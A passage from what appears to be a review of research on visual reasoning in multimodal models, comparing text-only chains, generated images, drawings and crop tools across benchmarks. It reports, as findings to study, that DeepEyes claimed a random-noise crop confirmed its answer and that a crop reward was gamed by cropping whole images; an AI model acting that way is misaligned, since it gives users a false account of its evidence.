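JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Even a harmful difference would satisfy this term, so L_distill also pulls the model towards a slowly updated copy of itself that has access to the correct answer.

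When Luo and colleagues altered the vectors and let the model continue, the final answer changed in 29 to 37% of cases with AnchorSim, compared with 15 to 17% without it. The loss directly rewards this sensitivity, so accuracy is the more interesting result. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 48.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 62.4%, but a model with only the first stage of training had already reached 59.7%, so AnchorSim itself added 2.7 points. About four fifths of the total gain came from three benchmarks (VSP, CoMT and SAT-R) for which the training data included related datasets. The score on VSP, a planning test, rose from 9.3% to 74.8% before AnchorSim was applied.

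## Which tasks gain from visual reasoning steps, and which lose

Researchers who propose a method usually choose the tasks used to test it, and the choice can decide the result. DeepEyes scored 90.1% on V\*Bench but 1.9% on the counting questions in the Visual Scaffolding tests. Other researchers have compared ways of reasoning, including text-only chains, across many tasks and models.

### Text-only chains on 12 kinds of task

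Jin and colleagues tested models on six kinds of perception task, such as reading text and locating objects, and six kinds of reasoning task. They tested 14 general models with and without a chain of thought, as well as eight models trained to reason at length. The work appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The general models lost accuracy on three kinds of task and gained on three others.

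| Task | Questions | Average change with a text-only chain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 200 | −4.8 |
| Locating a described object | 300 | −4.6 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | 200 | −3.3 |
| Science | 200 | +2.9 |
| Questions about several images | 200 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | 200 | +6.1 |

With 200 questions, a single score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over 14 models reduces some of this error, but every model answered the same questions, so the smaller changes in the table are uncertain.

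In one of the mathematics problems, four angles on a straight line measure x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered directly, it gave x as 168. When it reasoned step by step, it added the fractions to get 15x/12 = 180 and found the right answer, 144. The model has to look at the picture only once, to read the four labels, and the rest is arithmetic.

Counting has no such second stage. When asked to count the items in a picture of nine, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven and answered "7", so the list repeated the model's failure to see the other two. A chain can also lead a model away from a correct answer. On a number puzzle, GPT-4o correctly answered 3 when it responded directly. With a chain, it tried sums, differences and averages, settled on 6, and then gave 8 as its final answer.

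On logic and algorithm puzzles, the larger models did better with a chain of thought, while the smaller ones often did worse. This fits the CCoT experiments, where the prompt "Let's think step by step" lowered the SEEDBench scores of three open models and raised GPT-4V's.

Training a model to reason at length did not reliably increase the gains. Jin and colleagues compared five open reasoning models with the general models they were built on and found modest average improvements. They suggest that developers had trained the reasoning models mostly on mathematics. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved across the reasoning tasks, including by 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles.

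*ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) compares one model's direct answers with its answers after up to 4,000 tokens of text reasoning, on three levels of tasks. With reasoning, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on the first level and 8.5 on the second, but fell by 11 points on the third, from 36.4% to 25.4%.

### Where the chains break down

To find the weak steps, Jin and colleagues split problems into smaller questions called probes. A visual probe requires looking at the image, while a textual probe requires only reasoning or calculation. In the angle problem, reading which angles lie on the line would be a visual step, and solving 15x/12 = 180 would be a textual one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the probes and GPT-4.1 filtered them. People who checked a sample of 400 judged 93.0% of the mathematical probes and 88.5% of the logical ones to be sound.

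Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual probes than on the textual ones, and their visual scores tracked their scores on the full problems more closely. In a separate count of errors on logic puzzles, more than 80% were visual reasoning errors, in which the model identified the contents of the picture correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The printed prompt for filtering textual probes appears to contain a mistake. It tells GPT-4.1 to keep only probes that nobody could answer without the image, but textual probes should be answerable without it. If the researchers ran that prompt, some of the textual probes may have been visual too, and the true gap could be larger than 20 points.

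In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin and colleagues also examined whether models recheck the image as they reason. They divided each reasoning chain into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark where the model reconsidered the image and where it reconsidered its own logic. Models reconsidered their logic most often in the middle of the chain, but reconsidered the image less and less from start to finish. Attention weights in four models also shifted away from the image tokens and towards the model's own text.

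This agrees with the visual forgetting that Tian and colleagues described, but the marking scheme exaggerates it. GPT-4.1 was instructed to count a plain description, such as a red circle next to a box, as visual reflection, so a chain that describes the picture first and then calculates would show the same decline even if the model had no reason to look again.

In a further test, the researchers pixelated the part of each image that held the key information, so the right response was to decline to answer. The models expressed more doubt about the image and their reasoning but showed little ability to abstain. In one published example, o3 zoomed in on the hidden region, found no usable detail and declined, though a single example can't show how often it does this. Crop tools are also not enough by themselves. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a set of tools, it favoured calculators over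 the tools for examining images.

### Descriptions, scene graphs, edited images and generated images

If a text-only chain neglects the picture, a step devoted to the picture might help. In *Visual Thoughts*, Cheng and colleagues tested four kinds of step, in which the model wrote a description, wrote a scene graph, received a copy of the image that vision tools had marked up or enlarged, or received a new picture generated by DALL-E 3. The baseline prompt asked for none of these. The scores below are averages over nine sets of questions from MMVP, V\*Bench, M3CoT and CoMT, which includes tasks such as counting faces in a crowd.

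| Model | No visual step | Description | Scene graph | Edited image | Generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.4 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.6 | 56.6 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.8 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 62.4 |

On average across the four models, each form beat the baseline by 5.2 to 6.6 points, so the best form led the worst by only 1.4. Whether the prompt asked for a step about the picture mattered more than which step it asked for. The forms differed more clearly in token use, with scene graphs averaging 364 text tokens, more than twice as many as descriptions. For GPT-4o, an edited image scored 2.2 points higher than a description but used nearly nine times as many tokens, if the averages across models apply to it.

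The gains may be overstated because some baselines may be too low. GPT-4o-mini's baseline was 10.0% on one set of CoMT questions where guessing scores about 25%, so a visual step may have fixed a problem with its answer format. GPT-4o's baseline on V\*Bench works out to 54.5%, while Hu and colleagues had measured 66.0%, probably on a somewhat larger set.

Cheng and colleagues match each form to a type of task. For all four models, descriptions did best on MMVP, which asks about salient features of an image. Edited images usually did best on small attributes such as colour. Generated images did best on several multi-step questions, but they could destroy detail. Qwen2-VL's score on V\*Bench's attribute questions fell from 68.7% without a visual step to 51.3% with a generated image.

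The claim that scene graphs are best for relative positions is less well supported. Scene graphs won clearly for Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o and tied with descriptions for LLaVA-1.5. For GPT-4o-mini, the table lists descriptions at 52.17% on position and 61.84% on attributes. V\*Bench has 76 position questions and 115 attribute questions, so those percentages match whole numbers of correct answers only if the two columns were swapped. With the scores swapped back, descriptions beat scene graphs on position by nine points for that model.

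Cheng and colleagues also tried to explain what makes a visual step useful. People rated the steps from 0 to 3 for fidelity to the original image and for how clearly they expressed the relevant logic. Clarity correlated strongly with accuracy (above 0.8), while fidelity had almost no correlation with it (below 0.15). A rough sketch that isolates the right objects can thus be more useful than an exact copy. But raters may find a step clearer when it leads plainly to the right answer, which would produce some of the correlation between clarity and accuracy.

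### Correct images supplied by people: MIRA

An edited or generated image can be wrong, so its effect depends on both how well the system draws and how well the model reads the drawing. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) removed the first factor by supplying correct images. Its benchmark, MIRA, has 546 problems of 20 types, chosen because a person would want to draw something to solve them. In one type, a die rolls across a board, and the model has to add up the numbers that land face down. Annotators made 936 intermediate images for the problems.

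Each model answered directly, with a text-only chain of thought, and with the annotated images plus an instruction to reason from them. The figures are average accuracies for 15 closed models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Kind of problem | Direct answer | Text-only chain | Correct images supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 12.1 | 12.4 | 15.7 |
| Physics | 20.6 | 20.7 | 40.0 |
| Puzzles | 9.5 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
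| Cause and effect | 15.1 | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| All | 13.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |

Chains with images scored 4.7 points higher than text-only chains. Zhou and colleagues report an average relative gain of 33.7% over direct answers across all models, which looks larger because the starting scores are so low. All 15 closed models did better with images than with text-only chains, by between 0.4 points (Seed1.5-VL) and 10.3 (GPT-5-mini). Text-only chains made no difference on average compared with direct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.1 points lower with a text-only chain and o3 2.3 points lower, but with 546 problems each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so neither drop is conclusive.

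Most of the visible benefit is in physics. A diagram of the forces on an object lets a model solve the problem by calculation, as labelled angles on a straight line do in geometry. Scores on puzzles barely changed even when models were given the right pictures, and some models did worse. Seed1.5-VL dropped from 11.2% to 3.9% on puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 17.0% to 10.1% on cause-and-effect tasks.

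Even with correct drawings provided, the best model, GPT-5, solved only 25.9% of the problems. Allowing eight attempts instead of four, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right, raised scores by only about 3%. Text prompts that Zhou and colleagues tailored to each type of problem raised closed models' scores by an average of only 1.4 points.

The supplied images may also overstate how much drawing would help in practice. In one problem, GPT-5 must find the convex hulls of two sets of points (the outline a rubber band would make around each set) and count the red dots in the area where the hulls overlap. It failed when it reasoned in words and succeeded when given an image that showed the hulls. Because annotators had already drawn the hulls, GPT-5 only had to count the four dots in the overlap.

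For Bagel and Janus-Pro, two small models that both read and generate images, the measured gain from visual reasoning depends on the baseline. Zhou and colleagues report that the supplied images raised Janus-Pro's score from 4.9% with direct answers to 7.2%, a relative gain of 46.9%. Its text-only chain scored higher, at 8.9%.

### Images inside the reference solutions: CoMT

Cheng, Chen and colleagues, in *CoMT* (2025), took a different approach and wrote images into the solutions themselves. The benchmark has 3,853 multiple-choice questions of four kinds:

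- **Creation:** a geometry problem arrives in words only, and the solution starts by drawing the diagram.
- **Deletion:** the solution counts a crowd by masking faces a batch at a time.
- **Update:** the solution colours and labels the pieces of a tangram to recognise its shape.
- **Selection:** the solution extracts the places where two similar pictures differ, in order to count them.

The test scores only the final choice, so a model that cannot draw can still take it. Six models from 2023 and 2024 took it, and only Gemini Pro clearly beat the 25.5% expected from guessing, scoring 33.4% when it answered directly. A text-only chain of thought lowered every model's average score by 2 to 6 points. Asking for a description first lowered the average for five models and raised AnyGPT's by 1.3 points. Asking the models to visualize each state in text helped none of them.

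Three of the models could generate images, but at least 48% of their reasoning chains contained none. People who inspected the generated images judged 43% of them irrelevant and 45% logically flawed, which leaves about one in eight that could have helped. Gemini Pro could not generate images, yet it did better with solved examples that contained images than with text-only ones, as long as there were no more than four examples. These models are too old to indicate how current ones would score, but the results show that being able to generate an image is different from being able to decide which image a problem needs.

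### Fine detail and imagined scenes: results from autumn 2026

In their ACL 2026 survey, Dong and colleagues identify two domains where image steps help significantly. One is detail-oriented reasoning, which depends on careful perception. The other is "imagined-world reasoning", where the model must simulate something the picture does not show, such as a later position in a game, an added line in geometry or the result of a plan. Three studies from September and November 2026 test both domains with image generators, on newer models than MIRA's.

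The largest study is *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). A multimodal model writes a one- or two-sentence hint describing a helpful picture, a generator makes the picture, and the model sees both the original and new images before answering. The researchers tested 13 pairings of model and generator on ten tasks and compared the results with the same model's answers without a generated image.

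| Task | What it asks about | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboSpatial-Compatibility | Whether an object would fit somewhere | +13.1 |
| VisuLogic | Visual logic | −0.8 |
| VisualPuzzles | Visual logic | −1.3 |
| ChartQAPro | Charts | −2.4 |
| SAT | Spatial relations | −3.2 |
| RoboSpatial-Configuration | The arrangement of a scene as it is | −4.1 |
| ERQA | Tasks for robots | −4.3 |
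| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | −5.3 |
| Rover-TG | Links between text and images | −7.2 |
| V\*Bench | Small details | −21.0 |

Accuracy fell in 106 of the 130 combinations, by 3.7 points on average. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the strongest model in the study, lost 6.9 points with Google's own generator. When Qwen3-VL could choose whether to generate an image, it generated one on only 2 to 12% of questions and stayed within 0.7 points of its text-only score.

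The loss on V\*Bench is consistent with the survey's finding about fine detail, because a generator redraws the picture and a crop does not. In one failure, the generated image replaced a small blue stool with a large white one. Yu and colleagues compared real crops with generated ones on 43 V\*Bench questions where the hint had asked for a crop or zoom. Accuracy was 72.1% with the real crops and 51.2% with the generated ones. The difference is only nine questions, but its direction matches the earlier results with SEAL and with DeepEyes on very large photographs.

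RoboSpatial-Compatibility is the only task on which generated images helped consistently. It fits the survey's second domain because its questions are hypothetical. Yu and colleagues suggest that the images help because drawing the object in place shows exactly the scene in question, but much of the gain may come from writing the hint or from the longer prompt. When they gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same hint with and without the generated image, the image added only 1.9 points (95% interval −5.7 to 8.6). The hint and image together had gained 8.9 points over the ordinary baseline.

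The control result was worse on V\*Bench, where the image corrected eight answers and made 28 correct ones wrong, a net loss of 10.5 points. Absolute scores in these control runs are far below those in the main runs (49.7% against 69.6% for the same model and generator), so only the differences within a run are informative.

Two thirds of the failures the researchers examined began with a bad hint, often a generic request to crop or zoom that missed the information needed to answer the question. Poor images caused 28%, and faulty final inferences caused 6%. Correct reference images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's scores by just 2.1 to 5.1 points on three puzzle-like tasks, similar to the average gain on MIRA.

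Singhi and colleagues reached a more favourable result with ReImagin, which uses a loop like Visual Sketchpad's but replaces the specialist vision models with an image generator. The generator can combine two views of a room into a floor plan, or draw a car's path to help answer which object it will hit. GPT-5 scored higher with ReImagin than with no tools or with Sketchpad, and Gemini-3.1-Pro and Qwen3.5-27B did so on most of the six tasks. The gains reached 24% on tracing dashed lines between numbers and letters. Removing only the generator lowered performance on every task.

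Some of the gains are modest. On MIRA's puzzle-completion questions, Gemini-3.1-Pro rose from 37.2% to 42.3%, a gain of about one and a half standard errors. On relative depth, ReImagin scored 2.9 points higher than the baseline without tools, less than half of Sketchpad's gain with its depth estimator.

Several differences between the two studies could explain their opposite results. Singhi and colleagues chose tasks that call for a transformed picture and wrote a strategy for each one, such as making dashed lines solid before following them. Yu and colleagues used general benchmarks and mostly left the model to work out what to draw. The hint failures suggest that this is the main difference, though fixed task-specific hints raised Qwen3-VL-8B's scores by only 0.7 and 2.2 points on the two tasks where Yu and colleagues tried them. Singhi and colleagues also used a newer generator, and for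 the floor plans they sampled ten images each time and had Gemini-3.1-Pro pick the most faithful.

Strategies may not need to be hand-written. Singhi and colleagues had a model propose prompts, test them on at most 100 example questions and revise them over four rounds, at a cost of about $214 per task. The resulting strategies recovered most of the gains, and some resembled the hand-written ones, such as drawing an arrow from the front of a moving object.

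The model in *ThinkMorph-SSL* can generate images itself. Forcing it to include images in its reasoning gave the same accuracy as text reasoning on V\*Bench and lower accuracy on MMSI, the benchmark with the two-view room questions. The researchers conclude that a model needs training in two separate skills, producing a useful image and using it to advance the reasoning.

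## Whether models use the intermediate images: tests that remove or corrupt them

When a model scores higher with crops or drawings, the gain may come from its training, the plan it writes in words, or code that computes the answer. To test whether the images themselves help, researchers remove them, blank them out, or replace them with wrong ones while keeping the rest of the method the same.

Tests that remove or corrupt the intermediate images can support three different findings. Suppose a model is shown the table laid for five, where the fifth plate has no fork, and it crops that plate and correctly answers that not every guest has a fork.

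- The crop helps if the model would have answered wrongly without it.
- The answer depends on the crop if putting a crop of plate 2 in its place changes the answer.
- The model uses the crop correctly if its next step agrees with what the crop shows. Given plate 2 by mistake, it would notice and look again.

A model's answer can depend on an intermediate image that does not help it. If the model has already found the missing fork in the full photograph, it gains nothing from a crop, but a crop of the wrong plate could still lead it to the wrong answer. A model can also depend on a crop and misread it. Removing the image tests whether it helps, and swapping it tests whether the answer depends on it. Testing whether the model uses the image correctly is harder, because someone has to compare the model's next step with the picture. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data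 Selection* requires correct use both for crops that contain their target and for crops that miss it.

### See2Think: true, false and missing drawings

In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,200 questions, 100 in each of 12 categories. Six categories use diagrams and puzzles, two use 3D scenes, and four use real-world scenes, such as robots handling objects. To exclude questions that a description could answer, they had one model write a detailed caption with the question in view and another try to answer from the caption alone. They dropped any question that the second model got right in at least three of five attempts. They also rewrote most multiple-choice questions as open ones, so only 127 still offer a set of candidates. The questions that remain need the original image but may not need an intermediate one.

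Each model answered every question under four conditions:

1. Text-only chain: the model reasons in words from the original image.
2. Planned drawing: the model may write drawing instructions, but nothing carries them out, and the prompt forbids treating them as evidence.
3. Rendered drawing: a renderer carries out each instruction and returns the new picture.
4. Corrupted drawing: an image editor returns a natural-looking picture with changes to evidence that matters for the question. The model does not know this.

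The renderer is deliberately more limited than Visual Sketchpad's tools. It receives only the current image and an instruction, such as to draw a line, add a label or crop at coordinates the model gives, so it can only mark or enlarge what the image already shows. This rules out two other sources of Sketchpad's gains, computation in code and information from specialist vision models. It also means that most drawings add no information to the original image.

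The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Text-only chain | Planned drawing | Rendered drawing | Corrupted drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Only o3 scored higher with rendered drawings than with the text-only chain, by three questions out of 1,200. GPT-5.5 answered 67 fewer correctly with the drawings. Corrupting the drawings lowered every model's score, by between 0.9 and 4.4 points. Averaged over the four models, nearly all of this loss comes from one group of tasks.

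| Task group (questions) | Text-only chain | Planned drawing | Rendered drawing | Corrupted drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams and puzzles (600) | 47.5 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| 3D scenes (200) | 63.4 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Real-world scenes (400) | 39.1 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.4 |

On the 3D scenes, rendered drawings did no better than words, but the answers still depended on them. Corrupting the drawings lowered scores by 13.6 points on average and by 19.5 for o3. In one example, o3 counts the objects in a certain relation to another object, and altered markers change its count from 2 to 5. It could have checked the original picture, which was still in its context.

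On diagrams and puzzles, corruption made almost no difference. The models may have ignored the drawings there, or the uncorrupted drawings may already have been so poor that further damage hardly mattered. GPT-5.5's geometry scores fit the second explanation. It scored 81% with words, 46% with rendered drawings and 55% with corrupted ones, though the nine-point difference between the last two could be chance on 100 questions.

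Some of GPT-5.5's loss does not come from the rendered images, since its geometry score had already dropped to 60% when it only planned drawings. The text-only prompt asks for a complete solution at once, while the other three conditions ask for one step at a time, which may work poorly for geometry. The comparison between planned and rendered drawings is also imperfect, because the prompt for rendered drawings requires a drawing in the first step and the prompt for planned drawings leaves that choice to the model. Only the rendered and corrupted conditions share a prompt, so the evidence on whether models depend on the images is stronger than the evidence on whether the images help.

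### Where the drawings went wrong

Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade all 4,800 chains with rendered drawings. In each chain, it picked the most important drawing and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of three points: whether the instruction targeted relevant evidence, whether the renderer carried it out correctly, and whether the later reasoning used the result. The table gives the averages.

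| Model | Relevant instruction | Correct rendering | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.616 | 0.772 |
| o3 | 0.978 | 0.614 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.976 | 0.630 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.958 | 0.594 | 0.871 |

The models nearly always chose something sensible to draw, but only 29% of the drawings received the top score for rendering. In one failure, Gemini specified a mark on the object whose material it had to identify, but the mark appeared on the wrong object.

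Better rendering would have prevented some of the harm from intermediate drawings but produced little benefit. Yan and colleagues compared each model's answers when it made drawings with its answers when it only planned them. On 3D scenes, drawings with a rendering score of 0 changed 6.4% of answers from wrong to right and 15.7% from right to wrong. For drawings with a score of 1, the figures were 8.5% and 8.2%. Fully correct drawings produced a net change of −1.2 points on diagrams and +0.9 on real-world scenes.

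A model can also use its drawings more than other models do and still be less accurate. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest score for use and the lowest accuracy, while Gemini had the lowest score for use and the highest accuracy. On 3D scenes, the grade for use does measure how much a model depends on the drawing. Corrupting the drawings lowered accuracy by 3.5 points where GPT-5.4 had found no use of the drawing, 10.3 where it had found partial use and 15.5 where it had found clear use. The other two groups show no such pattern.

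Two people checked the grading on 240 chains, most chosen because something had gone wrong. They considered 93% to 97% of the judgments at least partially reasonable, but disagreed more about which were fully reasonable. For correct rendering, one rated 83.8% of the judgments fully reasonable and the other 56.7%. The averages are therefore good enough to show that rendering is much weaker than planning, but differences of a few hundredths between models mean little.

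Because an image editor can fail to corrupt a drawing as intended, people inspected 120 of the corrupted drawings. They found that 57% met every criterion at least partially, including that the change was misleading and the picture still plausible. On those 68 cases, the number of correct answers fell from 29 to 23, a drop of 8.8 percentage points in accuracy. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the main table understates dependence on the drawings.

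With corrupted drawings, the models gave a different answer to between 33% (Gemini) and 54% (Qwen) of the questions, far more than the fall in accuracy suggests. Many of these changes must have been from one wrong answer to another. Some would have occurred even if the model had answered the same question twice, so the percentages are an upper limit on the effect of the corruption.

### Wrong crops that leave the answer unchanged

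See2Think prompted general models to draw. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner learned to crop through reinforcement learning, so they might rely more on the images they get back. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* tests this on questions where the models did crop. The researchers randomly shifted and resized each crop's box until the old and new boxes shared less than about a tenth of their combined area, then put the resulting crop into the chain and left the text unchanged. For comparison, they had GPT-4o insert small mistakes into the text and left the crops unchanged. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Its last two rows are for a model trained with the remedy described below.

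| Model and change | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, wrong crops | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| DeepEyes, wrong words | −13.1 | −13.3 | −9.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner, wrong crops | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Pixel Reasoner, wrong words | −8.2 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| With the remedy, wrong crops | −3.7 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| With the remedy, wrong words | −17.8 | −17.8 | −16.9 |

The accuracy of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner hardly depends on their crops. Wrong crops don't change it by an amount distinguishable from chance in any of six comparisons, while wrong words lower it by a distinguishable amount in all six.

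The gap between words and crops is harder to interpret because the two changes are not equally severe. A mistake in the words can state something false about the object in question, while a misplaced crop usually just shows a different part of the scene, and the model can still answer from the original image. See2Think's corrupted drawings are closer to false statements, which may be one reason they did more damage on 3D scenes.

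Models also tend to rely on their own text. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tested this in ten models by starting their reasoning with a false claim about the picture. Without the false claim, the models averaged 81.7% on GQA. On GQA questions that a model had answered with a probability above 0.99, it recovered from the false claim in only 47.5% of cases on average. So if a model's answer changes when its text is wrong, that does not show that the original text was a careful reading of the image.

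In the faithfulness study, GPT-4o also judged the original crops for relevance and sufficiency. A crop is relevant if it supports the model's answer, and the crops are sufficient if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from them alone. On V\*Bench, 50.0% of DeepEyes's chains had relevant crops and 59.4% had sufficient ones, compared with 26.2% and 41.0% for Pixel Reasoner. Sufficiency may be higher than relevance because GPT-4o can guess correctly on multiple-choice questions. Both models often reached the right answer with a crop that did not show it.

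The researchers blame the training rewards, which pay both models for cropping whatever the crop shows. Their remedy, sufficient-component cause model learning (SCCM), pays for the content of the crop:

R = r_acc + r_format + α · r_s · r_m

The term r_s is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answers correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The term r_m is the average number of image tokens that crops added per attempt in the group, divided by the number added in this attempt. If the average is 600, an attempt with 300 tokens gets r_m = 2 and one with 1,200 gets 0.5, but neither earns anything extra if its crops are insufficient. Without r_m, the model learned to crop huge areas, sometimes the whole image, which is always sufficient.

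SCCM raised sufficiency on V\*Bench to 75.9% and relevance to 61.3%. The gain in sufficiency was expected because the reward targets it, although GPT-4o judged the final results and Qwen provided the reward. The model's dependence on the crops rose much less. Wrong crops now lowered accuracy on V\*Bench by 3.7 points, or about seven questions, which is more than chance would produce, but the losses on HR-Bench were still within chance. The researchers found no consistent relation between better crops and higher accuracy. A crop that shows the evidence still helps a person check an answer, even if the model did not need it.

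### Problems that only the tool can solve

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether Thyme and DeepEyesV2, the successor to DeepEyes, solve problems with tools that they cannot solve without them. Both models write code that edits images or does calculations. In the paper's opening example, a question about the material of a glove, the agent's code only reloads and displays the original photograph, and a model without tools answers correctly on the first attempt.

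The comparison covers each model with its tools, the same model with a prompt that forbids code, and a text-only reasoner. The text-only reasoner is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the same pool of data as DeepEyesV2, after another model rewrote the tool steps as plain reasoning.

| Model | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 8K | TreeBench | ChartQA | MathVerse | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme, tools | 82.7 | 72.5 | 38.8 | 87.7 | 47.3 | 37.5 |
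| Thyme, no tools | 83.8 | 72.3 | 37.5 | 87.2 | 41.6 | 37.5 |
| DeepEyesV2, tools | 82.2 | 72.3 | 41.5 | 88.1 | 52.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepEyesV2, no tools | 80.6 | 71.1 | 33.1 | 83.3 | 48.6 | 43.1 |
| Text-only reasoner | 83.2 | 72.5 | 42.2 | 83.4 | 51.6 | 46.3 |

Tools raised DeepEyesV2's score by 8.4 points on TreeBench, another test with real-world images, and by 4.8 points on charts, but lowered it by 5.3 points on WeMath. The text-only reasoner matched or beat DeepEyesV2 on most of these benchmarks. Across all the tests, 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were also solved in at least one of the two settings without tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

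Those percentages are weaker evidence against the tools than they seem. The settings without tools get two chances at each problem, and two runs of any model will give different results on a few problems, so an overlap close to 90% would appear even with a moderately useful tool. Thyme also called a tool on only 255 of the real-world benchmark questions, under 15% of the total, so tool results could not have affected the rest.

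The questions on which a model called a tool are more informative. Guo and colleagues sorted them by whether the same model answered correctly with and without tools.

| Model | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Right only with tools | Right only without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 52.3 | 29.0 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Thyme | 71.3 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Tool use corrects almost exactly as many answers as it makes wrong, with one exception that the paper does not stress. Of the 123 mathematics problems on which Thyme called a tool, the version with tools got about 27 right that the version without tools got wrong, and the reverse happened on four. That split is very unlikely to be chance, but the code may have helped by calculating, so the result is not evidence that the images helped.

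To find out which part of a tool call matters, the researchers edited finished chains and had the model answer again. They either kept the call and blanked the result, or kept the result and deleted the call. On V\*Bench, DeepEyesV2 scored 83.8% with blank results, slightly above the 82.2% of its full method, so its answers there did not need the returned image. On MathVerse, it scored 48.0% with blank results and 40.2% without the calls, both below the full method's 52.2%. The code in a call can record the steps of a solution, which would explain why deleting it lowers accuracy more in mathematics. For Thyme, the rates at which answers stayed right or stayed wrong differed by at most 2.5 points between the two edits.

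A judge model identified chains in which the tool supplied new and correct information that the model then used, and people audited 40% of the judge's labels. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of these problems and Thyme solved 79.4%, so in those cases the models used the tool's result correctly but did not need it.

### Corrupting crops during a run

Both crop experiments so far edited finished reasoning chains. Text written after the original crop may describe what it showed, so a model that rereads this text could answer without the crop. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by replacing crops during the run. Each time a model requested a crop, it received one of the same shape from a random place in the image and wrote its later steps in response to that.

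The tests covered six open models, including Mini-o3, which specialises in long visual searches, and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Each model also ran with its tools switched off. The scores are for V\*Bench. The forced-answer column comes from a rerun in which models that had used up their 12 crops had to answer anyway.

| Model | Crops per question | No tools | Tools | All crops wrong | All crops wrong, forced answer |
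|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | |
| Pixel Reasoner | 0.9 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | |
| Thyme | 0.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.1 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.1 | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 2.1 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

DeepEyes neither gains from its crops nor depends on them. This agrees with the earlier test and makes a leak an unlikely explanation for that test's result. Thyme's small loss is weak evidence of whether it uses its crops, because it crops in only about one question in ten.

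By contrast, Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models score 48 to 64 points lower when the crops are wrong. Much of the drop occurs because the models detect that a crop is not what they requested, which is part of using images correctly, but then retry until they run out of attempts. Mini-o3 went from 2.1 crops per question to 9.1. Forcing the models to answer removes the penalty for never finishing, but Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 11 points lower with wrong crops than with no tools, and Mini-o3 nearly 46 points lower. Both models therefore depend heavily on their crops, even though good crops had raised their scores by only 6.9 and 5.5 points.

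The models responded differently to the glove question. DeepEyes requested a crop, received random coloured noise, and wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material", as if the crop had confirmed it. Mini-o3 wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove and chose another box. Qwen3-VL-8B, given a black picture, apologised for a technical problem and answered from the original image. Its V\*Bench score fell by 29 points with black pictures and 61 with random crops, so it handled an obvious failure better than a plausible one.

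### Measuring one crop at a time

A whole-run test cannot separate a useful crop from a useless one in the same chain. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the model's preference before and after each crop. On multiple-choice questions, they stopped the chain at a given point, opened the answer, and read the probability of each option. The gap is

g = P(correct option) − P(strongest wrong option)

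They read g after the requested crop and again after a random crop in its place, with the preceding text unchanged. The visual evidence gain is the difference:

VEG = g(requested crop) − g(random crop)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the gap g is 0.30 before the crop, 0.80 after the requested crop and 0.55 after a random one. The call raised g by 0.50, of which 0.25 came from making a call at all and 0.25 from the content of the crop.

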